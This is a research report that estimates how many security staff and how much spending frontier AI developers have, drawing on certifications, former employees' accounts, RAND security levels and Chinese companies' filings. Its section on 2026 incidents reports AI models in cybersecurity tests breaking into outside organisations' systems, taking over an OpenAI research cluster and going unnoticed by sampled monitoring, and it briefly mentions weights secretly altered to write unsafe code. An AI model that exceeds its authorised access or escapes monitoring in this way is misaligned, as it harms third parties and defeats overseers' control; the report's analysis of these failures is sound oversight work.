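None of these schemes publishes a required number of security staff, and cost data are scarce. Providers pay their FedRAMP assessors directly, so the programme has "no insight into these costs" (FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*). In January 2026 it proposed making companies report them, but it dropped the plan a month later after receiving responses from 30 commenters. Some indicated that companies might falsify the figures (*FedRAMP's Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs (2026)*). Commenters also objected that services differ too much in size and complexity for a fair comparison.

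The best available figure for the initial cost of FedRAMP authorization is an average of $2 million, which Coalfire's *FedRAMP opens the door to charging CSPs* attributes to an independent study. Coalfire sells FedRAMP assessments and was questioning whether providers should pay more, so it had some reason to choose a high number. The $2 million includes new specialists, consultants, software and the assessment itself. If half of it went on staff who cost $500,000 a year each, that would fund two people for a year.

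Another way to estimate the minimum headcount is to add up the jobs. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five people. Perhaps three engineers could manage access, updates and activity records, and two compliance staff could collect evidence and deal with auditors, for a total of ten. A company that paid an outside firm to watch for intruders overnight, or relied on on-call staff, might need only about five. These are rough guesses for one modest service. A product with hundreds of millions of users would need more people, whether or not anybody audited it.

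More certifications don't require proportionally more people. If staff review access rights each quarter, the same records can serve as evidence for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP. Automation also reduces the work. FedRAMP's 20x rules require at least two automated checks for each security indicator at Class C and four at Class D, so engineers may spend a lot of time building the checks but less gathering evidence by hand.

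At a developer with 4,000 employees, ten security staff would be 0.25% of the company, about a twentieth of the 5.2% that Anthropic reported for security and security-adjacent roles in May 2025. A minimum this low doesn't help much in estimating the actual number.

Small companies pass the same audits. The FedRAMP marketplace had 648 entries in May 2026, including services still awaiting approval. OpenAI's entry listed one agency authorization, as did the entry for FleetCommander, a product for managing vehicle fleets. FleetCommander's maker has a much simpler system to protect and far less reason to expect an attack by a foreign intelligence service, so it can meet the requirements with a much smaller team. Its controls may be adequate for the risks it faces.

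A missing approval is equally weak evidence of a small security team, because whether a developer appears in the marketplace depends more on its customers than on how many security staff it has. Meta had no marketplace entry in May 2026, but it can reach government users through Amazon and has billions of users' accounts to protect. Chinese developers have little reason to seek US government approval, and China has its own protection scheme.

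### What auditors can see

The case for certifications is that auditors can inspect things the public can't. They can request system settings, read incident records and interview the people who run the controls. A press release about strict access rules might only describe a plan, but a SOC 2 Type II auditor can pick access requests from the past year and ask who approved them.

This kind of sampling is good at finding common failures. If a fraction *p* of requests lacked approval and the auditor checked *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a sample of 25 requests, that chance is about 93% if 10% lacked approval and about 22% if 1% did. An audit should therefore catch a company that routinely ignores its own rules, but it could easily miss a single unapproved request made by a spy.

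Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, since the company that hires them can choose someone else next year. But they risk their reputation and possibly their licence if they approve controls that don't exist. FedRAMP adds a check because its staff and government agencies can examine the evidence, and they don't depend on the developer for fees.

A developer could make its audits much more informative by including the research clusters and publishing the scope. Some developers have already committed in their safety frameworks to separate audits that could cover these clusters and have a published scope. The auditor wouldn't need to reveal which controls protect which servers. A short statement that the audit covered every system holding model weights, with the dates and the number of failures, would give outsiders better evidence than another certificate for a chatbot.

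For now, a large customer often knows more about a developer's security than the public does. A bank that signs a confidentiality agreement can read the developer's SOC 2 report, including which controls failed, and refuse to buy until the developer fixes them. Agencies considering ChatGPT can see which systems the assessment covered and which tasks OpenAI leaves to them. The bank and the agencies wouldn't necessarily learn how many people work on security, but they could ask before signing a contract.

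## What do former employees, outside researchers and incidents suggest?

According to former employees, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, which is one of the few public clues to the size of a security team. Outside researchers mostly judge frontier AI developers to be at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, though they have not measured this. None of them appears to have estimated how many security staff any developer employs or what it spends on security. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how slowly companies noticed problems than of how many people were looking for them.

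### What former employees saw

In 2022 Anthropic's security team consisted of Jeffrey Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time. Ladish left that year and described the team's later growth in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. By then Jason Clinton was leading "a few dozen people", and Anthropic planned to double that number soon.

This figure is close to a core headcount, because Ladish was talking about the security team itself. It also fits what Anthropic said three months later. At a company of 600, for example, 8% would be 48 people. But it is vague and second-hand, since Ladish had left well before the talk.

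William Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee in 2024 that OpenAI had not prioritised its internal security (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He had worked there for three years as a member of technical staff before resigning in February 2024, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. He said that for long periods, hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

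The risk of a model being stolen depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each of 300 engineers has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of stealing a model or giving in to someone who wants it. The chance that at least one does so is about 26% a year, and cutting access to 30 people lowers it to about 3%. A handful of engineers might be able to restrict access this way, so the weakness Saunders described doesn't necessarily mean the security team was small. Managers may have put researchers' convenience first.

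Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving. That same month, OpenAI promised more staff for round-the-clock security operations and tighter limits on internal information. Saunders was describing earlier years, so the promise doesn't contradict him.

Insiders know which rules people actually follow, but each sees one part of a company for a limited time. Saunders had left after losing faith in OpenAI's decisions and was asking the Senate for regulation, which gave some motive to stress the company's failings. But the claim is specific, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. Ladish runs an organisation that studies dangerous uses of AI, and also wanted more government involvement. The growth of Anthropic's team doesn't help the case for that, so Ladish is more likely to have reported it fairly.

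Employees who speak out are not a random sample, and the silence of most former employees is weak evidence that security was good. Saunders attached an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity. Understaffing security is not usually illegal, so an employee who criticized it in public might have little protection.

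Both accounts are dated, because they describe much smaller companies and older models. Newer accounts come mainly from unnamed people. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. AsiaOne's unnamed sources also said that OpenAI employees had warned about lapses for years. If these accounts are right, OpenAI had people who noticed problems but was weak at acting on what they noticed.

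### How secure do outsiders think developers are?

Ladish's "informed guess" in early 2024 was that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, able to stop most opportunistic hackers but not all well-funded criminals. Lisa Thiergart gave a similar estimate in *Security*, a 2025 talk on data centres and model weights. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry who want to make SL5 achievable. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post from mid-2026, put developers broadly at SL3.

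| Source | Date | Conclusion | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | February 2024 | Most developers are between SL2 and SL3 | Judgement of a former insider |
| RAND | 2024 | If AI advances rapidly, developers will need to invest far more than they seem likely to | Interviews with 32 experts |
| *Security* | May 2025 | Most are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; a few may be starting SL4, and some are much lower | Judgement of someone who works with developers |
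| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 2026 | Many developers probably already protect their training methods at the lowest levels | Expert workshop and interviews |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Mid-2026 | Developers are broadly at SL3, with some SL4 measures | Judgement, partly from company documents |

A real measurement would require skilled attackers to try to break in. Ladish pointed out that even this has limits, because leading state groups are much better than the testers a company can hire. State groups can also use illegal methods, such as planting spies among the staff.

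These sources agree partly because they influenced one another. Ladish acknowledged that the talk was shaped by discussions with Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who worked on RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed some of the developers' own security staff, and thanked Clinton by name. These staff know the defences best, but they have reasons to present them favourably or to argue for bigger budgets. The five similar conclusions are therefore weaker evidence than if they had been reached independently.

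Some details are hard to reconcile with the estimates. Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops in 2025. RAND's benchmark for SL2 requires weights to stay on servers, so a developer that allowed this did not meet a basic requirement of the level that most were supposedly finishing. *Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise calls Anthropic's baseline security low, while placing developers in general at SL3. It also credits Anthropic with an SL4 measure that lets only approved programs run. Anthropic's security could well be strong in some areas and weak in others.

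The estimates rose only slightly between 2024 and 2026, but developers may have improved more than this suggests, because the attackers that a system must stop to reach each level are getting faster. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A team that installed fixes once a week would usually have been quick enough in 2022 but could easily be too slow now. Just staying at SL3 may therefore require more staff or more automation every year.

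### What higher levels would take

The only cost estimate in these sources is Ladish's guess that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget, and Ladish admitted to having no well-calibrated figure. Anthropic's revenue and adjusted margin imply costs of about $15 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A third of that would be roughly $5 billion, nearly three times its adjusted operating profit for the quarter.

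The cost of SL5 could be a smaller share of a developer's budget today than in 2024, because developers now spend far more on computing. Some security costs, such as special hardware, rise with the number of computers, but others, such as vetting employees, depend mostly on the number of people. If most of the cost of SL5 depends on the number of people, its share has fallen.

Some staffing demands come from rules that prevent people from sharing work. For the most sensitive training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend separate compartments, and at their highest level no employee would work in more than one. A developer with five such compartments would need about 25 people to give each its own round-the-clock support, compared with five for a shared team. At the level below, the researchers want two people present for sensitive access. They also want compulsory holidays and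 job rotation, so that colleagues can spot irregularities while someone is away. Each sensitive job would then need at least one trained substitute.

Money alone won't supply these people quickly. Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that developers depend heavily on technical staff who aren't US citizens, and that government-style secrecy would slow research too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts largely agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but not on whether it was worth the expense. People with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted these measures were worth the cost.

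The time estimates also vary. Ladish understood RAND's early findings to mean that some of the research needed for SL5 could take five years. In May 2025, Thiergart's task force hoped to make SL5 available to US developers within three years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that building and accrediting the most secure facilities can take years, so a developer that might need them should start planning early. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026.

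RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that companies could already use proven technology to build very secure data centres for running finished models. These centres would have few outside connections, restricted physical access and software that rarely changes. They might suit an emergency service but not researchers training new models, who change their software constantly.

Almost everyone who has studied the highest security levels expects developers to need government help. Thiergart and Ladish considered it necessary for SL5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it may be necessary for some measures at the top two levels. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, addresses its four recommendations to governments. Governments could vet staff, share intelligence about attackers and test developers' defences.

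Governments could also change what developers are willing to spend. Ladish argued that if only one company paid for SL5, it would fall behind its competitors. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They judged that government-enforced standards would give the best protection against foreign states but would cost the industry most. Industry-run certification would be cheaper but probably laxer, because companies could refuse to join. They rated each option's burden from low to high and gave no dollar figures.

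### What the 2026 incidents add

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In their accounts, the companies give unusually precise dates for when they noticed it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known unauthorised activity | May | April |
| First known warning inside the company | Late May | July 23 |
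| Company identified the attacks on outsiders | July 20 | July 24 |
| What prompted the discovery | Its own security alert on July 19 | OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 |
| Public disclosure | July 21 | July 30 |

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw a model reach the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand its wider significance. Security staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own models.

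A larger staff might have followed up the first signs, but a clear rule about whom to tell could have achieved the same at very little cost. OpenAI has since clarified who must respond to such signs and who can stop a test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems, but that monitoring wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they might do worse on a different kind of problem.

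The incident is also relevant to OpenAI's own defences, because its models gained full control of one of its research clusters on July 19. The company says this didn't affect customer data. The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour, but only for part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to cover July 7 to 13, while Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote that the review period began on June 26. On either account, the period ended before the models took over the cluster, so the review left out the events that reveal most about OpenAI's internal security.

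Anthropic says its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor" in the three cases it disclosed in July. The tests ran in an outside company's environment, where internet access had mistakenly been left open. They had no connection to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

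That position is reasonable if "internal security" means keeping intruders out of Anthropic's own systems. But a month later Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security". It admitted that its large security effort that spring had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outsiders. The engineers it had temporarily reassigned to that effort therefore could not help with those tests.

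Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the fact. When it searched 141,006 test runs in July, it found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. If a company checks a random fraction *f* of its runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of six bad ones is 1 − (1 − *f*)^6, which is about 6% for a 1% sample and 47% for a 10% sample. A 95% chance would require checking about 39% of the runs.

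Software must have done most of this search. Anthropic identified all three incidents by the day after it started, whereas one person reading the records of 141,006 runs at five minutes each would need about 11,750 hours, or nearly 300 working weeks. The company evidently could find the incidents quickly once it decided to look, so a shortage of staff is a less likely explanation for the delay.

Human mistakes and dishonesty caused several other known lapses. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists two accidental disclosures by Anthropic in March 2026, one of information about an unreleased model and one of source code. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, a company with a strong reputation for security. These cases are evidence about particular controls, but any of them could have happened at a company with a large security team.

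### What Congress asked

Members of Congress have asked how the incidents happened, how the companies detected them and what they disclosed. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that 29 lawmakers had written to OpenAI. Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a similar letter to Anthropic from 22 members, dated August 10. Its 17 numbered questions cover monitoring, warnings and reporting to leaders, but not security headcount or spending.

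Anthropic replied on August 24, and Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company hadn't released its logs or fully answered most of the questions. Casar wrote that the most notable omission was how many times in the past year Anthropic's models had acted outside their authorised environments. Casar also found it troubling that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for roughly three months, which Anthropic's own dates support, and saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". This last point is harder to establish because Anthropic might have expanded its monitoring later anyway, though another company's disclosure did prompt the search.

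Casar comes close to asking about staffing in one follow-up question, about whether anyone collected network records from the test environments and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". Hiring more people elsewhere in security would not have helped if nobody was responsible, but a larger team or better software might have helped if one person was responsible for thousands of tests a day.

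Casar also called OpenAI's reply insufficient. He wrote that the company's systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5 but that tests had continued both times. Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages that its agents had apparently posted on public websites over several weeks. He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches.

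The lawmakers want new rules for AI, and Blumenthal used the letter to promote a bill, so they have a reason to emphasise failures. Their factual claims rely largely on company disclosures and outside researchers. The lawmakers would get better evidence on resources if they also asked how many people monitored tests on a given date, how many tests those people covered, and how much of the work was automated.

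### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many happen, what fraction of them somebody detects and what fraction of those somebody discloses. Suppose one company has 40 incidents, detects 20% of them and discloses half of what it finds, so the public hears of four. A second company has 10 incidents, detects 90% and discloses all of those, so the public hears of nine. The second company looks worse, although it had a quarter as many incidents.

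During Anthropic's July review, its count of known cases rose from zero to three in two days, although all three had already happened. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything, so without the review these cases might never have been counted. A developer that did no such review could have had more incidents with none on the public record.

Counts also depend on what a company treats as one incident. Anthropic grouped six test runs into three incidents because four of the runs affected the same organisation. Casar wrote that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, yet the attack is usually counted as one incident. Different reports can also describe the same event. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.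 This may be the contractor misuse described in Anthropic's August Risk Report, so a researcher who combined the two sources could count it twice.

The time between an incident and its discovery is more informative than the number of incidents, especially when it is also known who discovered the incident and how much activity the company was monitoring. A developer that adds staff or better software should find new incidents sooner. Its average delay could still rise at first, because a thorough search also finds old cases, such as the roughly three-month-old one that Anthropic's review added. A better comparison is between incidents that began before the improvement and those that began after it.

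## How do Chinese developers compare with Western ones?

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong, have to publish facts about their workforce that US rules let companies leave out. Neither gives a security headcount when describing its information security, but their workforce totals limit how large that headcount could be. MiniMax's total employee pay in 2025 was $84.3 million. Anthropic took in more than twice that every day in the third quarter of 2026, so MiniMax almost certainly spends far less on security than Anthropic does. It is much harder to tell whether Chinese developers devote a smaller share of their staff to security.

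### What Hong Kong filings show

Hong Kong's stock exchange requires listed companies to report each year on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Zhipu (2026) approved its first ESG report in March 2026, and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) contains a similar one.

| Disclosure for 2025 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the end of the year | 937 | 415 full-time |
| Research and development | RMB 3.18 billion (roughly $450 million) | $252.8 million |
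| Departures | 445 people | 9.6% of men and 6.1% of women |
| Who handles security | A committee and a data security team | Data protection officers and responsible departments |
| Security incidents | None | No material data breaches |
| Electricity | 1.12 million kilowatt-hours | 1.02 million kilowatt-hours |

In its code, the exchange asks companies for staff numbers by gender, age, region and type of employment, and for turnover rates. It also asks how they protect consumers' data and their own intellectual property, but doesn't ask specifically about model weights. This is probably why both companies write mostly about privacy in their security sections. US rules let companies choose most of the workforce measures they report, but require annual reports to describe how a company manages cybersecurity risk and who is responsible for it.

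Turnover matters for security because everyone who leaves takes some knowledge of the company's methods or customers. If closing a leaver's accounts and checking their recent downloads took three hours, Zhipu's 445 departures would have taken about 1,300 hours, or two thirds of one person's working year. That isn't much work, but a single mistake could leave a former employee with access. MiniMax reports far lower turnover, partly because it counts only people who chose to leave after their probation.

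Zhipu, whose English name is now Z.AI, reports inconsistent staff totals. Its table lists 937 employees, a footnote lists 1,094 for the reporting period, and its stated turnover rate of 28.64% would imply an average of about 1,550. The 937 is probably right for the end of the year, because it falls between the 883 permanent employees reported for June 2025 and the 981 reported for June 2026 in Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Using the wrong total could badly distort an outsider's estimate of the security share, since 40 security staff would be 4.3% of 937 but only 2.6% of 1,550.

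Figures on what employees do are scarcer. According to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025), MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74% of them in research and development. The other 100 or so worked in other roles, and security engineers could be in either group.

MiniMax's electricity use averages 116 kilowatts, enough to run fewer than 80 high-end AI chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Zhipu's is enough for about 85, yet the company says it served its models in 2026 on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Almost all the computers they use must therefore be in other companies' data centres. MiniMax confirms that it rents computing from cloud providers and avoids owning hardware. If either company has few security staff, renting would be part of the reason.

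### Who does the security work?

At Zhipu, a security compliance committee oversees separate groups for information security, data security and personal information. Its members come from compliance and business teams, so many presumably have other main jobs and wouldn't count as core security staff. The data security team is more likely to count, but Zhipu doesn't give its size.

Zhipu also says that it monitors its network 24 hours a day, scans for weaknesses and runs simulated attacks. Keeping one person on watch at all times would take about five people, or 0.5% of the company, though software or an outside firm could cover the nights. In November 2025 Zhipu held drills for a data leak, tampering with core data, a database break-in and phishing. It says the drills exposed weaknesses and that it assigned people to follow up on the repairs. Its willingness to disclose this may suggest that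 it wasn't only trying to look secure.

Zhipu's data security training had 32 attendances in 2025. This figure is not a security headcount, because the trainees included contacts from business teams and one person could have attended more than once. It could be mistaken for one, since 32 people would be a believable 3.4% of Zhipu's staff. Zhipu's wider compliance training, which covered security awareness among other subjects, had 1,000 attendances, more than the company had employees.

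Chinese security teams are harder to count because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Zhipu uses it for protecting data, checking algorithms and controlling its models' outputs. The company blocks outputs using a list of more than 500,000 sensitive words, and has a team that attacks its content controls to find gaps. Most of this work belongs in broad headcount, because it doesn't protect Zhipu from intruders. Chinese rules require content control, so a Chinese developer could have a large *anquan* department but very few people guarding its models.

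A search of job postings for *anquan* would likewise return content reviewers as well as network defenders. Epoch AI's collection of 1,604 postings from six Chinese AI companies would still be a good place to start counting security jobs.

Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax names a security chief in its account of information security. Chen Yingjie, a non-executive director of MiniMax who manages investments for Alibaba, sat on the board of the cybersecurity company DBAPP Security until January 2024. Given Chen's investment job and non-executive role, Chen's seat on MiniMax's board is not evidence of spending on security.

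Zhipu also looks for flaws in other people's software, much as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing. By the end of June 2026, Zhipu had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including operating systems and browser engines. It also offers free audits to the volunteers who maintain open-source code. This work may well make the internet safer, but little of it would count as spending on Zhipu's own defences.

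### The Multi-Level Protection Scheme

China's closest equivalent to the certifications that Western developers hold is the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), which is compulsory. Organisations that run networks in China must grade their systems from level 1 to level 5 by the harm a failure would cause. They must register any system at level 2 or above with the police. At level 3, an approved outside firm must also test the system, normally every year.

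The scheme's main technical standard, GB/T 22239-2019, describes the attackers that each level should withstand, from individuals with few resources at level 1, through well-resourced organised groups at level 3, to state-level attackers at level 4. This resembles RAND's scale, but a system passes an MLPS test by having the required controls, whereas it reaches a RAND level only if it would probably stop that level's attackers.

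The standard sets undemanding staffing rules, while SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP mostly avoid setting any. At level 3, a company needs a security committee under a senior manager, a department in charge of security, and administrators for systems, auditing and security. The security administrator can't have another job. At level 4, several people must share responsibility for the most critical posts. A small developer could probably satisfy the level 3 rules with three to five people, about 1% of MiniMax's staff. Passing would therefore be weak evidence of a substantial security team, as Western certifications are.

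One advantage of the MLPS over FedRAMP as evidence is that it applies to networks in general, so a developer can't leave out a training cluster merely because it holds no government data. But to use this evidence, an outsider would need to know which systems a developer had registered and at what level. Zhipu's committee looks like the kind of body that level 3 requires, but the company's ESG report doesn't mention the scheme. The report instead lists certificates for information security, privacy and AI management, which foreign customers are more likely to recognise.

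Chinese law places further duties on companies that hold "important data", an official category for data whose loss could harm national security or the public interest. They must name a person and a department responsible for protecting it. MiniMax reported that its data was not in this category in 2025. If so, regulators had apparently not treated its model weights as important data, and the staffing rule didn't apply to MiniMax.

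### DeepSeek's open database

The best-documented security failure at a Chinese developer involved user data. In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open and control. It contained more than a million lines of activity records, including users' chats and secret keys, which programs use like passwords. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, dates Wiz's report to January 29 and quotes a warning that even unsophisticated hobbyists could have gained access.

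That database did not meet even SL1 as RAND defines it, because it would not have stopped an amateur. The rest of the company may have been more secure. The keys could have made the damage much worse if any of them gave access to other systems.

The exposed database is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek lacked a basic routine for scanning its own internet addresses. One engineer doing this regularly would probably have found the database, so the lapse doesn't show whether DeepSeek had two security staff or 50. The company was also under unusual pressure because its new app had just reached the top of Apple's App Store, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*. A company that suddenly gains millions of users can easily add servers faster than it checks them.

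It would be unfair to judge other Chinese developers by this case, or DeepSeek today by a mistake from almost two years ago. Clean records are also hard to interpret. Zhipu says it had no data leaks or cybersecurity incidents in 2025. A company with an online service and staff who receive email would normally have at least a few minor ones, so Zhipu probably counts only serious cases, or it may have missed some. MiniMax's claim that it had no *material* breaches is more cautious and easier to believe.

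### Small laboratories and large platforms

Differences in company size distort any direct comparison between Chinese and Western developers. The roughly 150 engineers whom Anthropic temporarily reassigned in 2026 would have been 36% of MiniMax's staff at the end of 2025. It is fairer to compare MiniMax and Zhipu with Anthropic in early 2024, when its security team had a few dozen people. A team of 36, for example, would be 3.8% of Zhipu's staff and 8.7% of MiniMax's.

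A small developer needs a larger share of its staff in security than a large one to protect its models equally well, because some security work doesn't shrink with the company. That share may also be hard to maintain as the company grows. MiniMax grew from 415 to 568 full-time employees in the first half of 2026. If it hired nobody for security in that time, the share of its staff in security fell by more than a quarter.

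Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance should be compared with Google, Microsoft and Meta, because a total security headcount for any of the six would include people who work outside AI, such as those who protect shoppers' accounts at Alibaba. None of the three Chinese companies appears to publish a security headcount for its AI work alone.

Counting all security staff across each corporate group would probably make the large Chinese platforms look much stronger than the small Chinese laboratories. Some of that difference would be real, because a group with experienced security engineers can quickly move them to an AI project. The rest would come from counting people whose work has nothing to do with AI.

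The large platforms may also do part of the small laboratories' security work. MiniMax evaluates its cloud suppliers before giving them access, monitors them, and sets out their security duties in contracts. MiniMax still needs staff to check that suppliers meet those duties, but a few people can do that for many servers.

### What publishing the weights changes

Zhipu publishes the weights of its models, and DeepSeek often does too. Publishing weights removes the most discussed reason for a developer to employ security staff, which is to prevent weight theft, but it saves less on security than it appears to.

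Suppose a closed developer has 100 security staff, 30 of whom protect model weights. If 25 of those 30 run servers and access controls that also protect the next model, publishing the current model's weights would let the company spare only five.

How much an unreleased model needs guarding depends partly on how soon the developer will publish its weights. Zhipu released six versions of its GLM model in about 11 months, on average just over two months apart. If it publishes each version's weights at release, someone who stole a version halfway through that interval would gain about a month's lead over people who waited for the release. A spy would therefore have much less reason to steal an ordinary GLM update than a closed model, whose weights may never become public.

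Larger advances are more tempting to steal. Zhipu is training a new base model, which will presumably take longer than a routine update, and an early copy could be valuable. Its existing models are strong at hacking. One scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of skill with software vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A thief might also want a version from before Zhipu added restrictions on misuse.

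Training methods are still worth stealing after a developer releases a model's weights, because the weights don't reveal exactly how the developer trained it. Zhipu, for example, uses one AI model to generate training material and another to check it, and uses AI agents to build practice tasks for later models. It describes some of this publicly but says it values the security of its core algorithms, code and data.

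Publishing weights can also make tampering more dangerous. If an attacker secretly altered a model before release, for instance to write unsafe code in certain situations, everyone who downloaded the official file would get the altered version. A developer that publishes its weights needs fewer people to keep them secret, but it still needs people to make sure the files are genuine.

Zhipu had to protect far more user data in 2026. In the first half of 2025, 84.8% of its revenue came from models that it installed on customers' own systems, where customers could handle much of the security. A year later that share was 13.5%, and the rest came from Zhipu's own online service, which had more than 7.4 million users by the time the company announced its results. Revenue from the service had grown about 28-fold in a year, while permanent staff had grown by 11%. Zhipu may have automated much of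 the extra security work.

Zhipu has also accepted in principle that open developers have secrets to protect. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. The commitments don't specify a budget or number of staff.

Both China and the West have developers that release open weights. Meta has let people download its Llama models, so Zhipu, which also releases open weights, is more like Meta than Anthropic in this respect. If Zhipu devoted a smaller share of its staff or spending to security than Anthropic, its open weights could explain part of the gap.

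### Less spending or less disclosure?

Small Chinese developers almost certainly spend little on security in absolute terms. If MiniMax had matched the 5.2% of staff that Anthropic reported for security and security-adjacent roles in May 2025, it would have had about 22 people in such roles at the end of that year. At MiniMax's average pay of $203,000, including shares, they would have cost about $4.4 million, slightly more than Anthropic spent in 2025 on guarding two of its founders.

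Chinese developers also pay less, so their lower spending doesn't mean they have proportionally fewer people. Zhipu's pay in the first half of 2026 works out to about $146,000 a year per employee, while OpenAI advertised $266,000 to $445,000, plus shares, for an infrastructure security engineer. $10 million would employ about 68 people at Zhipu's average, but only 28 at the middle of OpenAI's range. Security engineers at Zhipu may earn more than its average employee, which would narrow the gap, but comparing budgets in dollars would still make Chinese teams look smaller than they are.

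Some public evidence on Chinese developers is in places that AI safety analysts may not check. METR's comparison of 12 safety frameworks didn't include a Chinese developer, so someone who relied on it could think that Chinese companies publish nothing about security. Zhipu's ESG report, available in English and Chinese, covers access controls, monitoring, drills and training. It has little on model weights and insider threats, which Western safety frameworks cover better. ESG reports and safety frameworks have different purposes, and neither has to include a security headcount.

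The lack of a published security headcount is very weak evidence that a developer's security team is small. Suppose that 95% of developers with small security teams publish no figure, and that 90% of those with large teams don't either. An analyst who initially thought small and large teams equally likely would put the chance of a small team at only 51% after finding no figure. A company's total headcount is much more informative, because a developer with 415 employees can't have 500 people in security. Developers without a stock-market listing don't have to publish their total headcount either.

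## What range of headcount and spending does the evidence allow?

On plausible assumptions, Anthropic had between about 105 and 370 core security staff in September 2026, at a cost of $50 million to $600 million a year. The ranges are wide mainly because outsiders don't know how many of Anthropic's recent hires work in security, or how much of staff share awards to count as a cost. The same calculation for OpenAI requires assuming that the proportion of staff who work in security is the same as at Anthropic. There is too little evidence to estimate figures for Google DeepMind or xAI.

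### The method on round numbers

If a developer has 5,000 employees and 3–10% of them work in security, it has 150 to 500 security staff. If each costs $0.5 million to $1 million a year in pay, tools and overheads, the developer spends between $75 million and $500 million a year on security. The highest spending estimate is nearly seven times the lowest because the highest staff share is 3.3 times the lowest and the highest cost per person is twice the lowest.

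The ends of that range are unlikely because share and cost would both have to be extreme in the same direction. If the two are unrelated, and equal percentage steps within each range are equally likely, about 80% of combinations fall between $113 million and $332 million. The true range may be narrower, since a high share often reflects a broad definition of security staff that includes IT support workers, who earn less than specialists.

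### How many people work at each company?

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Both totals are from its stock-market filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

Estimates from workforce data are less reliable. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives 4,747 for June 2026, which looks reasonable. But its figure for the end of 2024 is 1,341, which is 43% above Anthropic's own. Some of the extra people may be contractors or people who name Anthropic as their employer without being on its payroll. Revelio Labs also lists 133 employees in sub-Saharan Africa with median pay of $14,000, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's wage bill.

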